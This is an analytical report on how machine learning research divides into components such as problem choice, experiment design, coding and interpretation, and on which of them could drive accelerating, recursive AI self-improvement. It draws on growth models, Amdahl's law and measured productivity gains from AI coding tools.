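# The Components of AI Research Ability and Which of Them Could Drive a Recursive Loop

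## The parts of a machine learning research project

Machine learning research is the search for better ways to build AI systems. Its components are choosing a problem, having an idea for solving it, designing an experiment to test the idea, writing the code, running it, and working out what the result means. AI systems now do part of this work at the companies that develop them. If they help to build better successors, and those successors help more, each generation could speed up the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. How far it would go depends on which components AI systems can take over. Faster coding may speed a laboratory up once before something else limits its progress, whereas better judgement about what to try might keep producing gains as the systems improve.

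### One project from start to finish

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes a benchmark that compares AI systems with human experts at planning experiments and learning from them. Its eight tasks are secret, but the paper includes the full instructions for an unused task. That task is a good example of a small research project.

The project starts with about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages (a token is a word or a piece of one). This pool mixes news articles and encyclopedia entries with cookie notices, navigation menus, spam and machine-translated pages. It has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. A researcher must select 500 million tokens from the pool to train a language model, a program that learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. The model has about 33.5 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, which is tiny by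 current standards. Its score is its average prediction error, or loss, on clean text that it has never seen, so lower is better.

*Choosing the problem* happened before any researcher started the task. Jaffe and Sherburn decided that researchers would improve the training text while the model's architecture stayed fixed, and that Zulu would count as much as Mandarin in the score. In a company, somebody would have to judge whether a better multilingual model was worth more than, say, a cheaper one, and no experiment inside the project can settle that.

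*Having an idea* means guessing what might work. The rules let a researcher delete lines from a page, so one idea is to remove the menus and keep the prose. Another is to have an existing language model grade each page by how closely it resembles clean text. The rules allow this, but they forbid using such a model to translate pages or write new ones. The training script reads documents in the order the researcher lists them, so a third idea is to put the best pages last.

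*Designing an experiment* means deciding how to test a guess. The first experiment that Jaffe and Sherburn print is a baseline with no filtering, default settings, and an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens for each language. The Zulu and Basque pools are smaller than that share, so the description calls for repeating them, which means between four and five passes over the Zulu text. The description also lists what the report must contain, including the loss for each language. Nobody expects this selection to perform best, but it provides a result for later selections to beat.

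Designing an experiment also means deciding whether a test justifies the compute it needs. The researcher has 40 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. By the usual rules of thumb (six arithmetic operations per parameter per token to train a model, two to run it), training the small model once takes about 10^17 operations. Grading the entire pool with a half-billion-parameter model would take about 5 × 10^18, fifty times as many as the training run the grading is supposed to improve. A sensible researcher would try the grader on a sample first, or find a much smaller grader.

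*Coding* means writing the program that reads the pool, counts tokens, assembles the selection and starts the training script. In TasteVal, a separate AI agent called the Coder does this for every participant, human or machine. The Coder may not make research decisions, so if a description leaves out something important, it marks the experiment as failed and reports what was missing. This rule helps separate design from coding, because anything a competent programmer would have to guess belongs to the design.

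*Running* the experiment means launching it, monitoring the loss, fixing faults and stopping runs that aren't making progress. This takes little work for a tiny model on one chip, but more as experiments get larger. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of the research institute Epoch AI. Those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while two who dealt with large ones described a serious burden, and one of these two painstakingly kept a spreadsheet of training jobs.

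*Interpreting the result* starts when the report arrives with nine losses and, by rule, no explanation from the Coder. Suppose the Zulu loss is high. The model may have memorised the repeated pages, most of the Zulu pool may be junk, or the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) may cut Zulu into pieces that are hard to predict whatever the training text. The first explanation suggests fewer repeats and the second a stricter filter. If the third is correct, the high loss is not evidence about the selection. Training again on the same documents in a different order would show how much the score varies by chance, and an improvement smaller than that is not evidence that a change helped.

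Then the researcher plans the next experiment. The steps are less orderly in practice, because a bug or a surprising result can start a smaller round of guessing and testing inside the larger one, as Owen's interviewees described.

### Efficiency and the kinds of compute

A better selection of text lets a laboratory get better results from the same chips, and forecasts about AI research depend on measuring that gain. "Compute" means computing power or the amount of calculation done with it. *Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to train a model, here about 10^17 operations.

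*Algorithmic efficiency* (A) measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of that compute, so A doubles if the requirement halves. As a simple measure, the paper uses the training time needed to match the prediction loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A rose 700-fold.

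*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. Suppose the small model reaches a certain loss after training on all 500 million tokens of unfiltered text, but reaches the same loss after 250 million tokens of filtered text. The filter has cut the training compute needed for that loss from 10^17 operations to 5 × 10^16, so A has doubled. Training on 500 million filtered tokens is then equivalent to 2 × 10^17 operations on unfiltered text, so effective compute has doubled without any new chips. If the laboratory also tripled its training compute, effective compute would be six times its original value.

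*Experiment compute* (E) is the compute the laboratory uses to try things out. If finding the filter took thirty trial runs and one grading pass over the entire pool, E would be 8 × 10^18 operations, eighty times as many as in the training run that finally used the filter. None of it counts towards the effective compute of the finished model.

These proportions are invented, but real companies also spend most of their research compute budget on something other than the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, over slightly later periods, are 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). Experiments account for at most the remainder, which also includes generating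 synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released.

The filter in the example counts as a gain in algorithmic efficiency even though it changes no algorithm. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for most of the measured gains, which makes the word "algorithmic" somewhat misleading, and some writers prefer "software efficiency". A single figure for A is also accurate only if an improvement helps equally at every model size. Epoch AI cites experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. So a filter that halves the compute needed to train a tiny model might help a large one more, or not at all, and finding out takes a larger experiment.

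### How different authors divide the work

One common way of dividing the work comes from Owen's interviews, published in August 2024. From hour-long conversations with eight people, he identified six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Six of the eight stressed that planning and hypotheses matter enormously, though these seemed to take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. Eight interviews are too few to establish how researchers across the field divide their time, but the mismatch between where the time goes and what determines a project's worth recurs often in later work.

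All eight researchers interviewed expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging. Only two predicted that AI agents would, in that time, implement experiments on their own from descriptions in ordinary language. TasteVal's Coder already does this in 2026, at least on small tasks.

One interviewee doubted that the work divides so neatly into parts, saying that in new research, writing the code yourself and noticing each decision is part of how you come to understand the problem. This is a fair objection to any list of components. Jaffe and Sherburn had one AI model do both jobs and found no detectable difference in its results, but they tested only one model on eight small tasks, and a model may not learn from writing code the way a person does.

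Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, roughly follow Owen and divide the work into a four-stage pipeline: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing results. Others use two categories. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, separates engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, picking the next idea). The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI systems will take over AI research, tracks coding and *research taste*, meaning skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly split the work into implementation and research taste.

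The two-bin schemes look alike and mostly agree about who does what in the data-selection project, but applying them to the pipelines causes problems.

| Component, with its instance in the example | Owen | Chan and colleagues | Anthropic | AI Futures Project | Jaffe and Sherburn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing problems: work on multilingual training text | Creating hypotheses | Ideas | Research | Research taste | Research taste |
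| Generating ideas: grade pages by likeness to clean text | Creating hypotheses | Ideas | Research | Research taste | Research taste |
| Designing experiments: equal shares, no filter, default settings | Creating hypotheses | Designing experiments | Research | Research taste | Research taste |
| Coding: write the program that builds the selection | Designing experiments | Designing experiments | Engineering | Coding | Implementation |
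| Running experiments: launch the training and watch it | Running experiments | Running experiments | Engineering | No separate category | Implementation |
| Interpreting results: explain the nine losses | Analysing results | Analysing results | Research | Research taste | Research taste |

Some of these placements are a matter of judgement, since few authors discuss borderline cases. The serious disagreement is over what "designing experiments" means. Owen uses the phrase for building a working prototype, making it efficient and debugging it, and puts planning the experiment one stage earlier, under hypotheses. Chan and colleagues also put writing and debugging code under design. Jaffe and Sherburn use the phrase for the part that involves no code. A claim that AI systems can now design experiments could therefore mean that they are good at programming or that they are good at choosing what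 to test.

Running experiments also has no agreed category. The AI Futures Project does not treat it as a separate skill and accounts for it through the limited supply of experiment compute. In TasteVal, the Coder launches each run, but the participant can watch the curves and cancel it, and that decision surely takes judgement. Anthropic's "engineering" is not quite the same as "implementation" either, because by its account a senior engineer also decides which problems the team should work on. Anthropic distinguishes setting a goal from carrying it out, but both of its categories include some of each.

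Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a shared list of research tasks, modelled on the US government's database of occupations, partly to give laboratories and outside researchers a common vocabulary. Until one exists, this report uses the six components in the table's first column. Here, designing an experiment means deciding what to test and how, not writing code. Research taste means skill at choosing problems, choosing and designing experiments, and drawing the right conclusions from them. *Experimental taste* is the part of research taste that applies once someone has supplied the problem. Generating ideas overlaps with both, because a researcher with a fixed problem still has to think of things to try. It is listed separately because someone can be very good at testing and combining known methods without ever coming up with a new one.

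The choice of words also matters for regulation. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research and development. Some proposals go further and would prohibit AI that improves AI, which requires specifying the work covered. A ban on AI systems "designing experiments" would cover ordinary coding assistants if a regulator used the phrase as Chan and colleagues do. If the regulator used it as Jaffe and Sherburn do, the ban would exempt coding assistants but cover the system that tells them what to build. Neither meaning settles what to do about an AI model that only grades web pages, even though its grades may determine how good the next model is.

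## When a gain in one part keeps raising the rate of progress

A gain compounds when it makes each further improvement arrive sooner than the last. Explaining this requires a model of how a laboratory's progress changes over time, whereas arithmetic on a single project is enough to explain a one-time speed-up.

### Faster coding and better judgement in one project

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which the researcher spends 50 coding, 30 waiting for experiments to finish, and 20 judging what to try and what the results mean. An AI system that makes coding ten times faster cuts the 50 hours to 5. The project now takes 55 hours, which is about 1.8 times faster. If coding becomes a hundred times faster, the project takes 50.5 hours, or 1.98 times faster. Even instant coding would leave 50 hours of waiting and judging, so faster coding alone can at most double the project's speed.

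The general rule is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for computers with many processors:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/s)

Here P is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part gets. As s grows, P/s shrinks towards zero and the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − P). In the example P is 0.5, so the limit is 2.

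This assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same amount of each kind of work. If code took almost no time or effort to write, the researcher might write more checks and catch more bugs before they ruin a run, replacing some of the waiting with coding. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is zero if the inputs only work in fixed proportions. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) estimates it at 0.25 for AI-generated code and human review, which makes them strong complements, so extra code adds little without extra reviewing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a formula for the resulting ceiling on output. With fixed proportions, unlimited speed on half the tasks at most doubles output, as in Amdahl's law. With an elasticity of 0.25 the ceiling is about 2.5 times, and with the 0.61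 that Tadepalli uses it is about 5.9 times. The 0.61 comes from an existing economic model rather than from measurements in AI laboratories, so the height of the ceiling is quite uncertain, although there is a ceiling in all three cases.

Better judgement, by contrast, reduces the number of experiments needed. Suppose the 100 hours consist of ten rounds, each with 5 hours of coding, 3 of waiting and 2 of judging. A researcher who chooses experiments well enough to get the answer in five rounds finishes in 50 hours, because each skipped round saves all three kinds of time. A coding tool could match that only by making coding instant, and it could never do better. A researcher who needed only three rounds would finish in 30 hours. With both five rounds and coding ten times faster, the work takes 27.5 hours, a speed-up of 3.6.

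Real laboratories may be able to make savings like these. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers and concludes that AI labour could probably get significantly more information from limited compute by improving experimental design, research directions and prioritisation.

However, halving the number of rounds is a one-time gain if nothing else changes, because each later project also takes 50 hours. For the pace to keep rising, faster research has to produce AI systems that are even better at research, and those systems have to improve quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of making new discoveries.

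### A growth model for AI research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model in which new ideas come from research labour and from the ideas people already have. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to algorithmic efficiency, A. In its usual form it is:

yearly improvement in A = k × labour^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much more a laboratory achieves by adding labour. Economists usually expect it to be below one because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

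The quantity 1 − β is the *self-feedback* of algorithmic efficiency, the percentage change in yearly improvement when A is 1% higher. Past discoveries can help with new ones, but they also use up the easy gains. Tadepalli's two examples from AI are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, each of which a laboratory can discover only once.

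Self-feedback has to reach one just to keep A growing at a constant percentage rate, because going from 2 to 4 takes twice as much improvement as going from 1 to 2. Suppose self-feedback is 0.5 and the staff stays the same size. If A first doubles in 12 months, the next two doublings take 17 and 24 months. If self-feedback were exactly one, every doubling would take 12 months. Above one, each doubling would take less time than the last even without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips, which is self-sustaining acceleration. According to Cunningham and colleagues, self-feedback is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and historical studies of software and AI algorithms also put it below one, which is too low for old ideas alone to produce acceleration.

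If this laboratory gets a coding tool that permanently doubles its pace, the constant k doubles, and the three doublings take 6, 8.5 and 12 months. Each doubling finishes sooner than it would have without the tool, but still takes longer than the one before. This is because a one-time speed-up changes only k. For progress to accelerate, yearly improvement would have to depend more strongly on A.

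Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of acceleration. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar threshold from a different model, which includes a delay between an AI improvement and its effect on research. He concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-amplifying loop. A company can advance quickly by buying chips and hiring people while its feedback is weak, and a company just past the threshold may at first progress at an ordinary pace.

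AI assistance strengthens the dependence on A by adding a second route. Higher efficiency gives a more capable model for the same training compute, which helps find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call this the *core feedback loop*. Suppose a 1% rise in A makes the model 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises yearly improvement by 0.8%. Then a 1% rise in A raises yearly improvement by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4% through the core loop. The elasticities multiply because each step scales the change from the step before. If any step has an elasticity of zero, the loop contributes nothing.

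Self-feedback operates at the same time, so its effect adds to that of the core loop. With self-feedback of 0.5 the total is 0.9, and each doubling of A takes about 7% longer than the last. If a 1% gain in capability raised yearly improvement by 1.2% instead of 0.8%, the core loop would contribute 0.6 and the total would be 1.1. Each doubling would then take about 7% less time than the last. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore:

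self-feedback + (response of capability to A × response of yearly improvement to capability) > 1

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate what might happen if AI systems did all the research. They assume research labour then grows in proportion to A, and leave out limits on compute and data. The core loop contributes λ, so the total is 1 − β + λ. They average estimates from three areas of AI research to get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so the total is 1.39. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months.

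A value of 1.40 for λ is strange, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they achieve. Steady growth in the historical data mainly lets us estimate the ratio of λ to β, but the pace of acceleration depends on the difference between them. If both numbers were half as large, the ratio would be the same and progress would still accelerate, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last, and progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for the ratio also extends below one, where progress would not accelerate.

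### The premise missing from Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

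The conclusion needs another premise. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50% better, which designs one that is 25% better, then 12.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better successor without human help, as Good supposed, yet none exceeds about 2.4 times the ability of the first. Even if every machine were 10% better than its predecessor and took the same time to build, ability would grow exponentially, but the growth rate would stay constant. Good's premise establishes that a feedback loop exists. For the growth rate to rise, the loop must also be strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvement.

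A defender of Good could reply that an ultraintelligent machine would be much better than people at finding difficult ideas. That may well be right, but it is a claim about the size of λ and the core loop, and it needs evidence. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) ask whether the quality of AI software more than doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Their rough judgement in March 2025 was that software improvements alone were about 50% likely to sustain acceleration after full automation, setting aside human obstacles such as regulation. They thought acceleration more likely if AI also improved chip design and production, because feedback through chips adds to feedback through software.

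Accelerating growth does not always last. According to figures from Davidson and colleagues, the human population took 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, and its next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Population growth has since slowed.

Progress can also keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, while Chan, Winter and colleagues use it for years of progress compressed into months or less. Ord shows that if yearly improvement were proportional to A × log A, growth would keep accelerating without reaching infinity in finite time. He also shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time needed to produce each new generation of AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. If a new model always took at least three months to train,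 there could be at most four generations a year, so finite improvements in each generation would add up to only a finite gain in any finite period.

### A test for a single component

The condition for acceleration treats AI's contribution to research as a single step, but a more capable model may help a lot with coding and very little with choosing problems. The step can be split by component. Each component's contribution is the percentage it improves when AI capability rises 1%, multiplied by the percentage yearly progress rises when that component improves 1%. The sum of these contributions is the total percentage rise in yearly progress from a 1% rise in AI capability.

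This gives three questions to ask about each component. How much does AI improve it? How much does that improvement speed up progress? Do further improvements keep speeding up progress? The last question is necessary because a component that looks important today can stop affecting the rate of progress as it improves.

In the 100-hour project, for example, coding takes half the time at the start, so making it 1% faster makes the project 0.5% faster. Once coding is ten times faster, it takes only 5 hours out of 55, and a further 1% makes the project 0.09% faster. When coding is a hundred times faster, a further 1% makes the project only 0.01% faster. So AI can keep making coding much faster with almost no further effect on the project. By Amdahl's law, faster coding alone can never make the project more than twice as fast, because the other 50 hours of work remain.

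Reducing the number of rounds by 1% makes the project about 1% faster. This is still true after the number has halved, because each remaining round contains the same mix of work, and it should stay true until few rounds are left. Judgement is therefore a promising place to look for a compounding gain, and research taste may also provide a second feedback channel that more labour would not. But the example assumes that AI systems can keep getting better at judgement, which is an empirical question, and limited experiment compute may restrict what better judgement can achieve.

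How much a gain in one component speeds up research also depends on the other components. If waiting and judging became ten times faster as well, the project would take 10 hours, 5 of them coding, and 1% faster coding would again make it 0.5% faster. Improving a component that had stopped mattering can therefore matter again once the slower parts catch up.

Cunningham and colleagues make a similar argument about the algorithms themselves. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need almost no compute, the total would only halve, so A could at most double. Progress might accelerate for a while and then stall, a pattern they call a "growth spurt". Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. A program that runs a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double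 that, whereas other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so a growth spurt in those areas could look like the start of a broader acceleration.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues also try to work out whether today's AI systems meet the condition. They rearrange it into three numbers whose product must exceed one.

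The *return to research* is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI assistants. The paper assumes that both A and research effort triple each year, which gives a return of 1.

They measure how capability responds to efficiency using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Comparing models' scores with their training compute gives a value of about 6.5 for this response, which means that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. They assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equivalent increase in training compute.

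The remaining number is how much each ECI point of AI capability raises research productivity. There is almost no direct evidence for it, so the paper calculates how large it would have to be. Since 1 × 6.5 × this number must exceed one, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity per ECI point. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

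They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a survey that Anthropic published with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers reported working about four times faster with AI. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold increase.

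The 9% is probably too high for this period. It relies on workers' own impressions, which the authors think are very likely exaggerated, and it applies an uplift for engineers to all research effort, including the parts that depend on compute. The fourfold figure and the 16-point gap also refer to different models. But 9% is an average, and the authors think the effect of each additional point has been growing. The threshold is also uncertain. They cite one estimate that efficiency across all stages of development grows tenfold a year, and if that is right while research effort only triples, the threshold falls below their estimate.

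| Change to the calibration | Threshold per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Uplift to workers is 2 times, not 4 | 15% | 4% |
| Uplift to workers is 1.4 times, not 4 | 15% | 2% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |

The uplifts of 1.4 and 2 in the table are the ends of the range in a survey of technical workers that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Other changes would raise the threshold. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding assistants grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would mean a lower return to research. If new algorithms only help in larger training runs, capability would also respond less to efficiency than the figure of 6.5 implies. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems,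 two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. They consider the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain step.

Tadepalli's calibration extrapolates from recent trends instead of workers' reports. For the rate of progress to keep rising in his model, AI systems must take over new research tasks quickly enough and get more work out of each unit of compute on the tasks they can already do. If only the automated tasks speed up, the human ones eventually limit progress. If AI systems take over more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same compute has to cover more work. Both measures must stay above one. His central estimates are 3.45 for the spread to new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52, respectively.

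Both numbers exceed one in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading that figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. His model also leaves out limits on training compute and experiment compute. In the model, the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, more than all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

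## Coding and engineering

AI systems have taken over more human work in coding than in any other component of AI research. Coding includes turning experiment descriptions into programs, finding out why programs fail, building the systems that store data and schedule training jobs, and rewriting training code to run faster. Automating these tasks mostly speeds up progress by saving people's time. Faster training code also saves computing time, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the chips it already has.

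### Why AI systems took over coding first

A computer can check most code quickly and cheaply. SWE-bench, a standard coding benchmark, gives a model a real program and a bug report, then runs the program's own tests on the model's fix. AI companies can train models in much the same way. The model attempts a very large number of programming tasks, a computer runs the tests, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever passed. No such test exists for a decision like spending the next three months on multilingual text. Researchers find out months later, if at all, whether the decision was right, and they don't see what the alternative would have achieved.

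Debugging often has the same advantage. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect two or three days. Anthropic hand-picked this success, but it illustrates why debugging suits AI systems, since Claude could test each guess by checking whether the job crashed.

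A program can pass all its tests and still be hard for the next engineer to understand. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all employees agree.

### What an automated coder would be

The AI Futures Project uses the term *automated coder* for an AI system that could replace a company's entire coding staff. More precisely, a system qualifies if a present-day AI company with no human coders, but with 5% of its compute available to run the system, would progress as fast as the same company with its human coders and no AI assistance.

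This milestone only requires the system to match unaided people. The group's earlier forecast used a much harder one, the "superhuman coder", which is equivalent to making all of a company's coders as good as its best, 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. Neither milestone requires any skill at choosing experiments.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't show whether a company has an automated coder. Claude could write 99% of the lines, but if it relied on engineers to tell it what to build every few hours and to notice when it had misunderstood, the work would soon stop without them.

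One of the forecasters would much rather extrapolate from regular, high-quality measurements of how much AI speeds up coders, but these don't exist. The obvious way to get them is a randomised trial, in which chance decides whether a developer may use AI on each task. A well-known trial in early 2025 found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) considers the results of its newer trial unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also couldn't accurately measure their time on each task. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than in early 2025, but it can't tell from the trial by how much.

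### What companies have measured

There is no good trial, so most of the evidence comes from companies' own records. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The true share may be higher, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and other software generated some of the rest.

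The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It also found that human review had become a bottleneck, since engineers still had to read the extra code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change first. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website, all of which engineers had missed.

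A more detailed study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the product. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

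Some of this increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools, and with the output of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use, although productive developers may simply use AI more. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods underestimate a gain that grows over time.

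Code review came under the same pressure as at Anthropic. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while its reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped largely by having people review a smaller share of pull requests, which fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

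The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise afterwards, which suggests that the bottleneck was partly due to policy and that the company could relax it without immediate harm. Relaxing it may be riskier in research. Customers eventually complain about a bug in a customer-support product, but a bug that makes an experiment test the wrong model may produce only a believable number, which then leads to a wrong conclusion.

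The company was a favourable place for AI tools because it had many new projects and no limit on spending. Pull requests rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance. Spending on Claude Code, one of the company's two AI coding tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

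### From lines of code to research speed

Pull requests and lines of code measure how much code people produce, but not its value. He and colleagues found that the extra pull requests were larger than before and included many new features, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. But they stress that none of their checks measures the value of the added code.

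Faster coding encourages people to do things that were not worth doing before. Imagine an engineer who works 40 hours a week. With AI, she finishes her usual work in 20 hours and spends the other 20 on dashboards and minor clean-ups that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken her 140 hours, so she seems to be 3.5 times as productive. But she never used to do the extra work because it was worth only a fifth as much per hour of manual effort as her usual work. If her usual work is worth 40 units, the extra work adds 20, so her week is worth 1.5 times as much as before.

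In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have happened, which suggests that nobody thought it worth four years of an engineer's time. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years of progress would exaggerate their value.

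Epoch AI faced a similar difficulty when it studied the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced developer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI. On a small but growing share of the days on which somebody contributed, that person's merged work came to more than 24 hours by these estimates. But a change can take a long time to reproduce without being worth much.

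The uplifts of 1.4 and 2 times in the earlier calibration come from a survey of technical workers by METR (2026). They are median answers to different questions about the value of people's work. The median respondent reported working three times faster with AI when asked about speed. METR's staff gave lower answers about value than any other group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

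*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, proposes a measure closer to research speed. This measure, *serial labour acceleration*, is how much faster every employee would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, to make up for losing all AI assistance. The author guesses that it was about 1.55 times at Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview, and 1.75 times for research engineering alone. The estimate rests on judgement, and the author says confidence in it is low. It is far below the fourfold gain that the median respondent reported in Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff.

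Low-value work can't fully explain that gap, because Anthropic's poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. Some respondents may have overlooked this condition or overestimated their gains, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower than four. The Redwood estimate seems more plausible to me as a measure of total labour because it also covers the parts of the job where AI helps least, but it is still a guess about a company its author could not observe directly.

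Faster labour speeds up research by a smaller factor, because experiments also need compute. Redwood's rough formula for algorithmic progress multiplies labour to the power of 0.55 by experiment compute to the power of 0.45. Redwood also assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs. A fourfold labour acceleration would then make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. An acceleration of 1.55 would make algorithmic progress 1.27 times as fast and overall progress about 1.18 times as fast. The exponents are also guesses. If the labour exponent were 0.3 or 0.7, both of which the author finds somewhat plausible, the 1.18 would become 1.09 or 1.24.

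| What the figure measures | Increase with AI | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines merged per engineer per day | 8 times | Anthropic, company records |
| Output on usual projects | 4 times | Anthropic, staff poll |
| Speed of work | 3 times | METR, survey |
| Value of work | 1.4 to 2 times | METR, survey |
| Pull requests per developer | 1.46 times | He and colleagues, main estimate |
| Labour of all kinds | 1.55 times | Redwood Research, informed guess |
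| Overall AI progress | 1.18 times | Calculated from Redwood Research's formula |

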